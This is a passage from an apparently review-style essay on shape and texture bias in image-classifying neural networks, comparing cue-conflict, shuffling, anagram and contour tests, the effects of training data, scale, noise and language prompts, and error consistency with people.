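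| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, vision transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

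The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the filter, far more than expected if it depended mainly on texture. It kept only 28% after the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape. That conclusion rests on the fine shuffle alone, since the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from the filter than from the coarse shuffle.

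The columns are hard to compare because the filter and the shuffle may not do equal damage. People also lost 24% of their accuracy from the fine shuffle, but only 2% from the filter. Comparing people and networks on the same pictures is safer. The basic ResNet-50 lost about three times as much as people from the fine shuffle and about ten times as much from the filter. Even if the network depends more on local shape than on texture, it depends on texture far more than people do.

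Shuffling also adds straight seams to the picture. As a control, Burgert's team drew the seams of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on these and 6.9% on the shuffled versions, while ConvNeXtV2 scored 91.1% and 34.7%. Moving the pieces clearly lowers scores, but the seams alone hurt the basic ResNet-50 badly and probably account for part of its fall to 28%.

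Newer networks may have trained on images similar to those in the tests. The modern training recipe for ResNet-50 includes CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph over another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some training techniques resemble their tests. Resistance to shuffling therefore may not mean that a network uses shape as people do.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. Burgert's team accepted a network's answer only if it gave the category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the highest-scoring category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle, almost as much as people, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 36.1%. People could answer "not clear", so it isn't obvious which rule gives the fairer comparison.

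### Photographs, scans and aerial images

Burgert's team then trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. These collections differ in their number of categories, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{sup}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{sup}}$ is accuracy with the cue suppressed, $A_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the original images, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, with ten categories and chance accuracy of 10%, a fall from 90% to 50% gives a relative accuracy of $(50-10)/(90-10)=50\%$.

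On photographs, disrupting local shape hurt performance the most. Recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88.0% of ImageNet categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, whose patterns are still visible in a small piece of the picture.

Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour to begin with. Removing texture reduced performance moderately on images of tissue and blood cells but only slightly on retinal and skin images. Texture mattered more for aerial images than in either of the other domains, and colour mattered too. A field or a residential area is largely a repeated pattern, so a network would be unlikely to rely on its outline.

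The photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks started from scratch. Pretraining those networks on ImageNet as well changed some performance losses considerably, but the broad differences remained. The same network design can therefore depend on different cues in different tasks. Dependence on colour or texture does not in itself set a network apart from people, since doctors also use colour in skin and tissue images.

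### What counts as texture

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers divide texture from shape:

| | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | A region whose statistics stay the same from place to place | The contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form |
| Burgert and colleagues | In practice, the fine surface detail that a filter smooths away | In practice, the structure that shuffling disrupts, global for large pieces and local for small ones |
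| Kim and colleagues | A pattern that repeats within patches of several sizes | Geometric structure that does not repeat, including distinctive small parts |

Geirhos and colleagues treat the deep wrinkles in an elephant's skin as texture. However, the filter Burgert's team meant to remove texture keeps sharp edges, so many of the wrinkles might survive it. A network that recognised elephants by their wrinkles could therefore look texture-biased in the cue-conflict test and still do well on the filtered images.

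Both sides recognise that shape and texture overlap. Geirhos and colleagues note that a texture can contain small shapes when seen up close, and Burgert and colleagues accept that the filter can leave details that people would still see as texture.

The fine shuffle should leave texture in Geirhos's sense largely intact, because shuffled pieces of elephant skin are still elephant skin. Yet the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy. Each piece of a 224-pixel photograph was about 37 pixels wide, slightly wider than the 33-pixel patches that are enough for a BagNet, which can't detect large shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 must therefore either use evidence that spans more than one piece or be very sensitive to the seams between pieces. This is a good reason to doubt that it recognises photographs by surface statistics alone.

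There is little disagreement about global shape, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without it. The role of intermediate-sized evidence, such as ears, beaks and wheels, remains in dispute. People can see all of these cues, so the findings still concern claim (b), the weight a model gives to visible evidence. The difference between parts and surface texture could be useful for translation, though, because people have words for ears and wheels but few for the statistics of a surface.

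#### A defence of texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the original conclusion and argues that Burgert's tests are hard to interpret because they never fully remove either cue.

Kayyam trained networks on 28-pixel images of striped squares and dotted circles, so either shape or texture was enough to give the right answer. When the test images swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture. Networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so in this task removing a cue gave the same result as putting the two cues in conflict.

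Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more varied training won't eliminate it. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments instead of global structure, which is compatible with what Burgert's team found.

The claim about design is less convincing. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no convolutional layers, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Stripes and dots may just be easier to tell apart than tiny squares and circles. When Hermann's team trained convolutional networks on Navon figures, shape was no harder to learn than texture.

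Kayyam makes a useful distinction between a bias built into networks and how informative each cue is in natural images. Burgert's tests can't separate the two, since a network might depend on local shape simply because that cue is informative in photographs.

### The same parts in a different arrangement

Shuffling shows how much accuracy a network loses without the usual arrangement of parts, but not how well it can use that arrangement. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the coarse shuffle, even though they can see how an animal's parts are arranged.

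Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test directly whether models can tell images apart by the arrangement of their parts. Each anagram consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The two pictures differ only in how the pieces are arranged.

The researchers made these pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise in small steps into an image that fits a text prompt. At each step, the program calculated one change that would make the picture look more like the first animal and another that would make the rearranged pieces look more like the second. It then combined the two. The final set has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal.

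A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. Its configural shape score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement entirely would give both pictures the same label and score zero.

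ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A network that recognised 41% of the pictures, with its correct answers spread independently across pairs, would get about the same score, so this low score doesn't mean that ResNet-50 is insensitive to arrangement.

The best models came close to human performance. They included SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learn to match images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. ImageNet accuracy predicted anagram scores poorly. A vision transformer trained on labels classified 76.35% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored 23.61% on anagrams. A SigLIP transformer of the same size scored 74.96% on ImageNet and 77.78% on anagrams.

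People clicked on icons in this study too, but every picture had one right answer, so the icons could hardly have created a preference for shape.

A network might score well just by using the seams between pieces, where small details line up differently in the two pictures. Doshi's team tested this with BagNets, which can use details on both sides of a seam but can't relate distant parts of a picture. The BagNets scored between 1.38% and 5.5%, so the seams don't help much.

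#### Shape bias without global shape

Across the 86 models, cue-conflict scores correlated only moderately with anagram scores (0.64). Training on stylised images raised shape bias a lot but hardly changed the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training and of a method that lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. These methods may weaken a network's use of texture, or strengthen its use of small contours, without teaching it how an object's parts fit together.

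Doshi's team also tested whether a model's internal representations were more similar for two different animals made from the same pieces or for the same animal made from different pieces. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than being the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In a large EVA-CLIP model, sharing pieces mattered more at first, but the later layers represented two wolves made from different pieces more similarly than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces.

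A further experiment tested where the information about arrangement comes from. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers limited each patch in DINOv2 to its close neighbours in the middle layers, the anagram score collapsed. When they blocked the close neighbours and allowed only distant patches, the score barely changed. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range connections for this task, and it depends on them more than the transformer trained on labels does.

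These results count against a general version of claim (c), that vision models lack the categories people use. At least some models group pictures of wolves together even when the pictures have no pieces in common. However, the test is narrow because all the pictures are generated paintings of animals, dark on a grey background. A network could also fail because it isn't used to the style.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

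People can hardly show a preference between two cues unless they recognise both. To test whether they do, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures, and they agreed with each other much less about the textures. Some of the strong human preference for shape in the original experiment may therefore come from people's inability to identify the textures, in which case the networks were often relying on patterns that people could see but couldn't name.

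Kim's team trace some of this difficulty to style transfer. Giving a keyboard elephant texture, for example, almost erases its shape. They also checked whether cue-conflict images separate shape from texture cleanly. If so, the categories that networks recognised best by shape in these images should also be the ones they recognised best as silhouettes and edge drawings. This held for edge drawings but not for silhouettes, which suggests that the images preserve local contours better than global shape.

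Restricting the permitted answers can also distort the results. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a test that excludes "rabbit" will record "cat" as its answer. With restricted labels, convolutional networks gave shape answers 20% of the time and texture answers 30% of the time on average. With all of ImageNet's labels available, these figures fell to 4% and 21%. Most of the shape answers in the restricted test were therefore not the networks' top-ranked labels.

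#### Separate pictures for each cue

Kim's replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The researchers started with 6,000 source images. To make the shape pictures, they cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture pictures, they took patches from inside the object and rearranged them.

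They then looked at where the correct label came in the network's full ranking of ImageNet categories:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$. First place counts as 1, second place as 0.5 and hundredth place as 0.01. The team calculated shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately, so one can rise without the other falling. They then divided shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a new measure of preference.

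| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |
| CMT-B, convolution combined with attention | 0.89 | 0.62 | 29.9% |

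AlexNet has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 or VGG-16 on cue-conflict images, but on the new test it recognises shape worst of the three and has the weakest preference for it. The reversal is even larger for adversarial training, which more than triples ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images but makes the network worse at recognising objects from their contours. That fits the anagram study, which found that adversarial training did not increase the use of arrangement.

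The two studies seem to disagree about stylised training, which raised shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73 in one but had little effect on anagrams in the other. Both results could be right, since a contour drawing contains many small shapes, and a network could learn to use those without learning how they fit together.

Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that were better at recognising either shape or texture also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, which is a reason not to treat the two cues as competing.

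#### Limits of the new measure

Kim's test no longer measures what a network does when cues compete. Its shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a network that was good at hourglasses and bad at strawberries would appear biased toward shape. Its line drawings are unlike the photographs used for training, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. The drawings also omit shading, and Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that shading conveys shape too.

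Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking whether it gave the results they expected. They assumed that four kinds of training, including stylised training, should increase the preference for shape and that adversarial training should not. Their measure matched these expectations, while Burgert's method did not show the expected shift for networks trained to use shape. But the expectations are open to dispute. Burgert's method also measures how much a network depends on a cue, which need not change along with its ability to recognise that cue.

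The choice of categories also has a large effect. When Kim's team repeated the test with categories that have no especially distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training produced a statistically significant increase in shape preference. A network's ranking on this test may therefore not hold for ordinary objects that people recognise by a mixture of cues.

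## How shape bias changes with model size, data and training

The four networks in the original cue-conflict test preferred texture to shape, with shape biases between 17% and 43%. Many later models prefer shape, and one that generates images from text scored 99%, above the human average of 96%. These scores support the view that texture bias was specific to one generation of networks and the way researchers trained them.

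Later models differ from the early ones in several ways at once, any of which could raise shape bias. They may have more parameters (adjustable weights) or train on more photographs, larger ones, or ones that the training program has altered more heavily. Some learn from captions, and some learn to generate images. A high shape-bias score does not show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people or resists adversarial attacks.

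### Altering the training photographs

Training programs usually alter each photograph slightly every time it is used, which is called data augmentation. In the standard version for ImageNet, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this favours texture, since a small rectangle from a photograph of an elephant might contain skin but no outline. When they always cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet.

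They also tried changes closer to what people experience, because most photographs in such collections show well-lit scenes, while people see objects in all kinds of light. They applied each change to a random half of the photographs. Random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Turning the photographs on their sides or upside down had no effect (19.4%).

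The effects added up when Hermann's team combined the changes. Each row in this table includes all the changes above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Matched shape | Matched texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
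| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to more photographs | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, while the share that matched neither cue hardly changed (39.9% at the start and 38.4% at the end), so the network didn't just get worse at recognising texture. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

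Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce accuracy, so most of the loss came from the later steps. This makes sense if texture helps distinguish ImageNet classes, which include many dog breeds with similar outlines, because a network that uses less texture will then make more mistakes.

### Training tasks and network design

If the labels in ImageNet encourage texture bias, networks that learn without labels might have less of it. Hermann's team trained ResNet-50 on several self-supervised tasks, then added a classifier that learned from ImageNet's labels. Shape bias was 14.4% when the network had learned to match altered copies of the same photograph, and 32.3% when it had learned to predict how far a photograph had been rotated. A network trained with labels scored 21.9% in the same set-up.

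SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the methods that learn without labels, at 37.0%. It too learns by matching altered copies of photographs, but its alterations include strong colour distortion and blur. A network trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage over standard training seems to come from the alterations rather than from learning without labels.

A larger comparison gave a similar result for resistance to distortion. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and the cue-conflict images. Most self-supervised networks performed much like ordinary supervised ones. SimCLR was more robust to noise and low contrast, but so were supervised networks trained on images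 altered in the same way as SimCLR's.

In Hermann's experiments, a network's design affected its shape bias less than the training photographs did. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention lowered its shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks other researchers designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no better than the rest.

The 2021 comparison found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. The two results are compatible because the attention network Hermann tested combined information only within small neighbourhoods, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer.

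The relation between shape bias and accuracy also depends on how the models differ. Among 16 successful designs that Hermann's team trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports a strong negative correlation among ImageNet models trained in different ways, including adversarial training. A better design may extract more information about shape without losing any about texture, while many training methods raise shape bias partly by discouraging the use of texture.

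In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried to increase shape bias with almost no training. A max-pooling layer shrinks a network's grid of activity by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Sawada's team spaced out the positions in each window to cover a larger area, kept the convolutional weights fixed and retrained only the final classification layer. They hoped this would help the network capture more of an object's overall form.

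The evidence that this worked is weak, because Sawada's team inferred shape bias from accuracy on six small datasets and never measured it on cue-conflict images. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes and from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs, but fell from 54.5% to 53.6% on sketches, which by their own measure depend most on shape. It also fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. They interpret that drop as reduced reliance on texture, but rearranging one layer without retraining the later ones could also damage the network in other ways.

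### More photographs and more parameters

In the 2021 comparison, the amount of training data affected accuracy on unusual images more than anything else did. The largest dataset had 940 million photographs, compared with 1.3 million in ImageNet, and some models trained on such large datasets outperformed people. Several of the newer models had a higher shape bias than standard convolutional networks, but none reached the human level.

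*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported the next large increase. Its model, ViT-22B, was trained on about 4 billion images and then trained further on ImageNet. It reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. A much smaller vision transformer trained on 14 million images scores 42%.

We can't tell from these two scores how much of the increase came from parameters rather than data, because both rose together. Image size may also have contributed. Dehghani's team did the final training at three resolutions, and the version that scored 87% used images 384 pixels wide, compared with 224 for most earlier networks.

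Separating these causes requires at least one more model. Dehghani and colleagues made such a comparison for a different task, estimating distances in street scenes. They compared ViT-22B with a smaller model trained on the same data, and with a third model, similar in design to the smaller one, trained on less data. The average squared error was 0.021 for ViT-22B, 0.024 for the smaller model and 0.027 for the third, so more parameters and more data both reduced the error. A comparison of this kind would show whether the same is true of shape bias.

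### Image generators as classifiers

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports still higher shape bias in models that generate images from text. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. Individual people score between 92% and 99%.

These models don't normally classify anything, so the researchers had to derive an answer from what they generate. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they did this in four steps:

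1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a clock".
3. Repeat this for every category.
4. Choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original image.

In symbols, the chosen category is

$$\tilde y=\underset{y}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x_\theta(x_t,y)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

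Here $x$ is the test image, $x_t$ is that image with noise of strength $t$ added, and $\tilde x_\theta(x_t,y)$ is the model's reconstruction for category $y$. The average is over noise samples $\epsilon$ and strengths $t$, with each strength weighted by $w_t$.

All three generators are smaller than ViT-22B and learned from less data, so their higher scores can't be due to scale alone. Jaini's team suspected that the noise used in training raised the scores. Most texture consists of fine detail, which noise hides before it hides an object's outline, so a model that learns to remove noise might come to depend on outlines. They tested this by training a ResNet-50 on photographs with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too.

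The last 21 points of that increase may have little to do with what the network learned, because noise in a test image hides the texture directly. The network with added noise also trained for 300 passes through ImageNet instead of 90, and longer training raised shape bias in Hermann's experiments. The experiment still shows that a standard design can become shape-biased on ImageNet alone, without text or extra photographs.

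Noise can't fully explain the generators' high shape bias, because Parti builds up an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Low resolution can't fully explain it either. Imagen worked with images only 64 pixels wide, which must have lost much of their texture, but Parti used 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512, and both had a shape bias above 90%.

Jaini and colleagues also tested two models trained to caption images. These models had a higher shape bias than most ordinary classifiers but a lower one than the image generators. Learning to generate text may therefore increase shape bias less than learning to generate images, though the models also differ in their data, design and training.

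### Language

CLIP's shape bias depends heavily on the wording of its text prompts. Jaini's team found a shape bias of 80% when they used one prompt per category and 57% when they averaged over 80 prompts. Averaging also raised accuracy across the 17 sets of images from 55% to 71%. The network was the same in both tests, so a 23-point difference between two models may be due to the prompts.

It isn't clear how much language contributes to CLIP's shape bias, but in 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate the causes of its resistance to distortion. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than usual. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's own method did very badly. They concluded that CLIP's performance depends on combining its training method with its transformer design.

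Many current systems connect an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a range of these vision-language models on the cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a lettered list of categories, their shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%. When they wrote short descriptions, most scores were in nearly the same range, though one model fell to 38.2%.

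Gavrikov's team suggest that language shifts models towards shape, because most of these scores are higher than the roughly 60% they measured for a common version of CLIP. Their closer comparison supports this less. They compared each of 11 vision-language models with the image network inside it, and found a statistically significant difference in shape bias in only four cases. Shape bias went up in two of these, by 4.2 and 7.4 points, and down in the other two, by 3.9 and 9.5.

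A larger language model didn't help consistently either. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the change was −0.2 points with 7 billion parameters, −2.7 with 13 billion and −3.9 with 34 billion. In the related LLaVA 1.5 family, the larger model gained more. So most of the difference between vision-language models and the old ResNet-50 seems to come from the image network.

Prompts had a clearer effect. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the main shape or the main texture, and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions to raise or lower shape bias. Prompts alone moved shape bias to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little change in the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Models were easier to steer towards texture than towards shape.

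If a model gives the texture answer to one question and the shape answer to another, its image network must have passed on information about both, which matters more to the question of shared concepts than the average scores do. The researchers found that the image networks do preserve both cues, and that the language model tends to suppress one of them. People do not always switch so freely, since many of those told to report texture in the original experiment still reported shape.

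### A training sequence modelled on infant sight

A model can have a high shape bias without being large or training on a huge collection of photographs. Babies at first see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program that imitates the gradual improvement of human sight from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the photographs stands for two months of life, so 25 years take 150 passes.

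The program changes three things as the network "ages". It reduces the blur, following measurements of how sharply people see at each age. It adds colour by mixing a grey copy of the photograph with the original in changing proportions. And it lets through more of the faint detail. For this third step, the program splits the photograph into patterns of light and dark, from broad to very fine, and removes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

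$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max\left(\left|\frac{t}{\lambda}\right|,1\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the photograph, and $C_t$ is people's measured sensitivity to contrast at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how high the threshold is at birth and how quickly it falls. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the whole photograph remains.

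Lu's team varied the settings on a collection of 280,000 photographs and kept three versions. They then used the same settings on a collection of 1.5 million, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and classified 63.0% of photographs correctly. The version chosen for accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but was 4.3 points less accurate. The version chosen for shape bias reached 90%, slightly above the 88% average for children aged four to six.

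That last version had scored 94% on the smaller collection. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings based on shape bias, but they got the 90% on a new collection without adjusting the settings further. They describe their results as the strongest reliance on shape reported so far. Imagen scored higher on the same test, at 99%, but needed far more data.

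Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes, and the change in contrast sensitivity mattered most. Shape bias was 73% when only contrast sensitivity developed, 41% with blur alone, 44% with blur and colour, and 85% with all three. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between networks with and without the contrast change is large. The team suggests that strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones its texture. This fits the effect of noise in the experiments by Hermann's and Jaini's teams, since noise, like low contrast sensitivity, hides faint detail.

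The order of the training images also affected shape bias. In a control experiment, a network that saw the same range of altered photographs in random order gave fewer shape answers than the network that followed the human sequence, especially in the middle and later stages of training. Ordinary data augmentation is closer to the random order, so it may miss part of the benefit.

The sequence raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers. It also did so with SimCLR and another self-supervised method, which use no text or labels while training the image network. Along with the ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs, these networks show that a model can become biased toward shape without training on captions.

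Texture bias therefore supports claim (b), that models weight visible cues differently from people, for many networks but not for neural networks in general. A ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 20% or 90%, depending on how researchers train it. The visual anagram tests showed that a high score does not establish that a network uses an object's whole outline, so agreement with people on shape bias needs support from other measures.

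### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Two observers can both classify 90% of photographs correctly and still get different ones wrong. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes fall on the same images, beyond what we would expect by chance. If $o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $\hat o$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated, then

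$$\kappa=\frac{o-\hat o}{1-\hat o}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 95% of images. By chance alone, they would both be right on $0.95^2=90.25\%$ of images and both wrong on $0.05^2=0.25\%$, so the expected agreement $\hat o$ is 90.5%. If they make their mistakes on exactly the same images, the observed agreement $o$ is 100% and $\kappa$ is 1. If they never make a mistake on the same image, $o$ is still 90%, but $\kappa$ is about −0.05.

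The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a bear and a model classifies it as a clock, the two responses count as consistent.

The following figures from Jaini and colleagues are averages over the 17 sets of unusual images, except for shape bias, which comes from the cue-conflict images:

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
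|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one phrase | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Vision transformer, 14 million images | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and tests | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

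Error consistency tends to rise with shape bias, but the link is loose. Imagen scores highest on both, but CLIP with 80 phrases makes more human-like errors than Stable Diffusion or Parti despite a much lower shape bias. The ResNet-50 trained and tested with noise has nearly four times the shape bias of the standard ResNet-50, but its errors are less human-like.

Jaini and colleagues report that even 0.31 is well below the consistency between two people. For comparison, Gavrikov's team compared vision-language models with the image networks inside them on the cue-conflict images and found values between about 0.51 and 0.79.

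Changing the image resolution can matter as much as changing the model. When the final stage of ViT-22B's training used images 224 pixels wide, the model had an accuracy of 84% and an error consistency of 0.197. With images 560 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 64% but error consistency rose to 0.281. Both versions have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 4 billion images.

Highly accurate models don't necessarily misclassify the same images that people do, either. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million photographs, classified 83% of the unusual images correctly and outperformed people on some distorted images, but its error consistency with people was only 0.17.

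In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models also made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and cue-conflict images. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and one network trained on 940 million photographs matched people's errors almost as consistently as people's errors matched each other's. On the other 12 sets, which included noisy, rotated and low-contrast images, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, a difference that the average over all 17 sets obscures.

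The five sets where models came closer to people mostly lack fine texture or pair it with a conflicting shape. A model that learns to use outlines may therefore fail on the same drawings as people but still respond differently from people to other kinds of distortion.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that training data determines a network's mistakes because different networks learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. If so, two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on its stylised version, should disagree more than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs. The researchers found this pattern. Some of the remaining gap between networks and people may therefore come from differences in what they have seen rather than in how they process images.

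### Shape bias and adversarial attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks, raises shape bias. Among the five versions of ResNet-50 in the 2021 comparison, those with stronger adversarial training had higher shape bias. Their errors also became somewhat more human-like, with consistency rising from 0.178 without adversarial training to 0.239 for one of the more strongly trained versions.

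But these networks coped worse than ordinary ones with many image changes not designed as attacks. Rotating the photographs by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. Their higher shape bias may not mean that they recognise shapes better, because the ratio doesn't show how well a model uses each cue, as Kim and colleagues point out.

A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily make a network more resistant to adversarial attacks. According to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, the most resistant networks are adversarially trained and have a shape bias of about 50%, which is not the highest in the comparison. Robustness might require a balance of shape and texture cues, or the most resistant networks in that comparison might just happen to fall in the middle.

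The networks trained in the infant sequence became more robust without training on any attacked images. Under a single-step attack at the highest strength Lu's team tested, their accuracy was 40%, compared with 17% for an ordinary network. Under a many-step attack, the figures were 39% and 11%. The development of contrast sensitivity accounted for most of the gain, as it had for shape bias. Because it removes faint patterns, it may raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

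Lu's team also compared their method with adversarial training, which took more than four times as much computing time. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks that use the gradient, but the developmental network was about twice as accurate under heavy impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. The researchers classify impulse noise as a kind of attack, but it is random rather than chosen to cause the most errors, so success against it is weaker evidence of robustness.

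A model with 39% accuracy on attacked images still misclassifies most of them. Larger training sets alone don't seem to remove the problem. CLIP learned from 400 million images, yet Salvatore's team could push its response to noise towards almost any caption. The models with the highest shape bias can therefore agree with people about the evidence people can see while still using evidence they cannot see, as in claim (a).

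### Which images a model treats as alike

Measures of shape bias, error consistency and robustness to attacks all depend on a model's final label. Claim (c) concerns categories, so a more direct test would compare how people and models group things. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which images that people judged similar also tended to be close together in the hidden layers of convolutional networks. A network that labels images more by texture than by shape can evidently still represent their similarity somewhat as people judge it.

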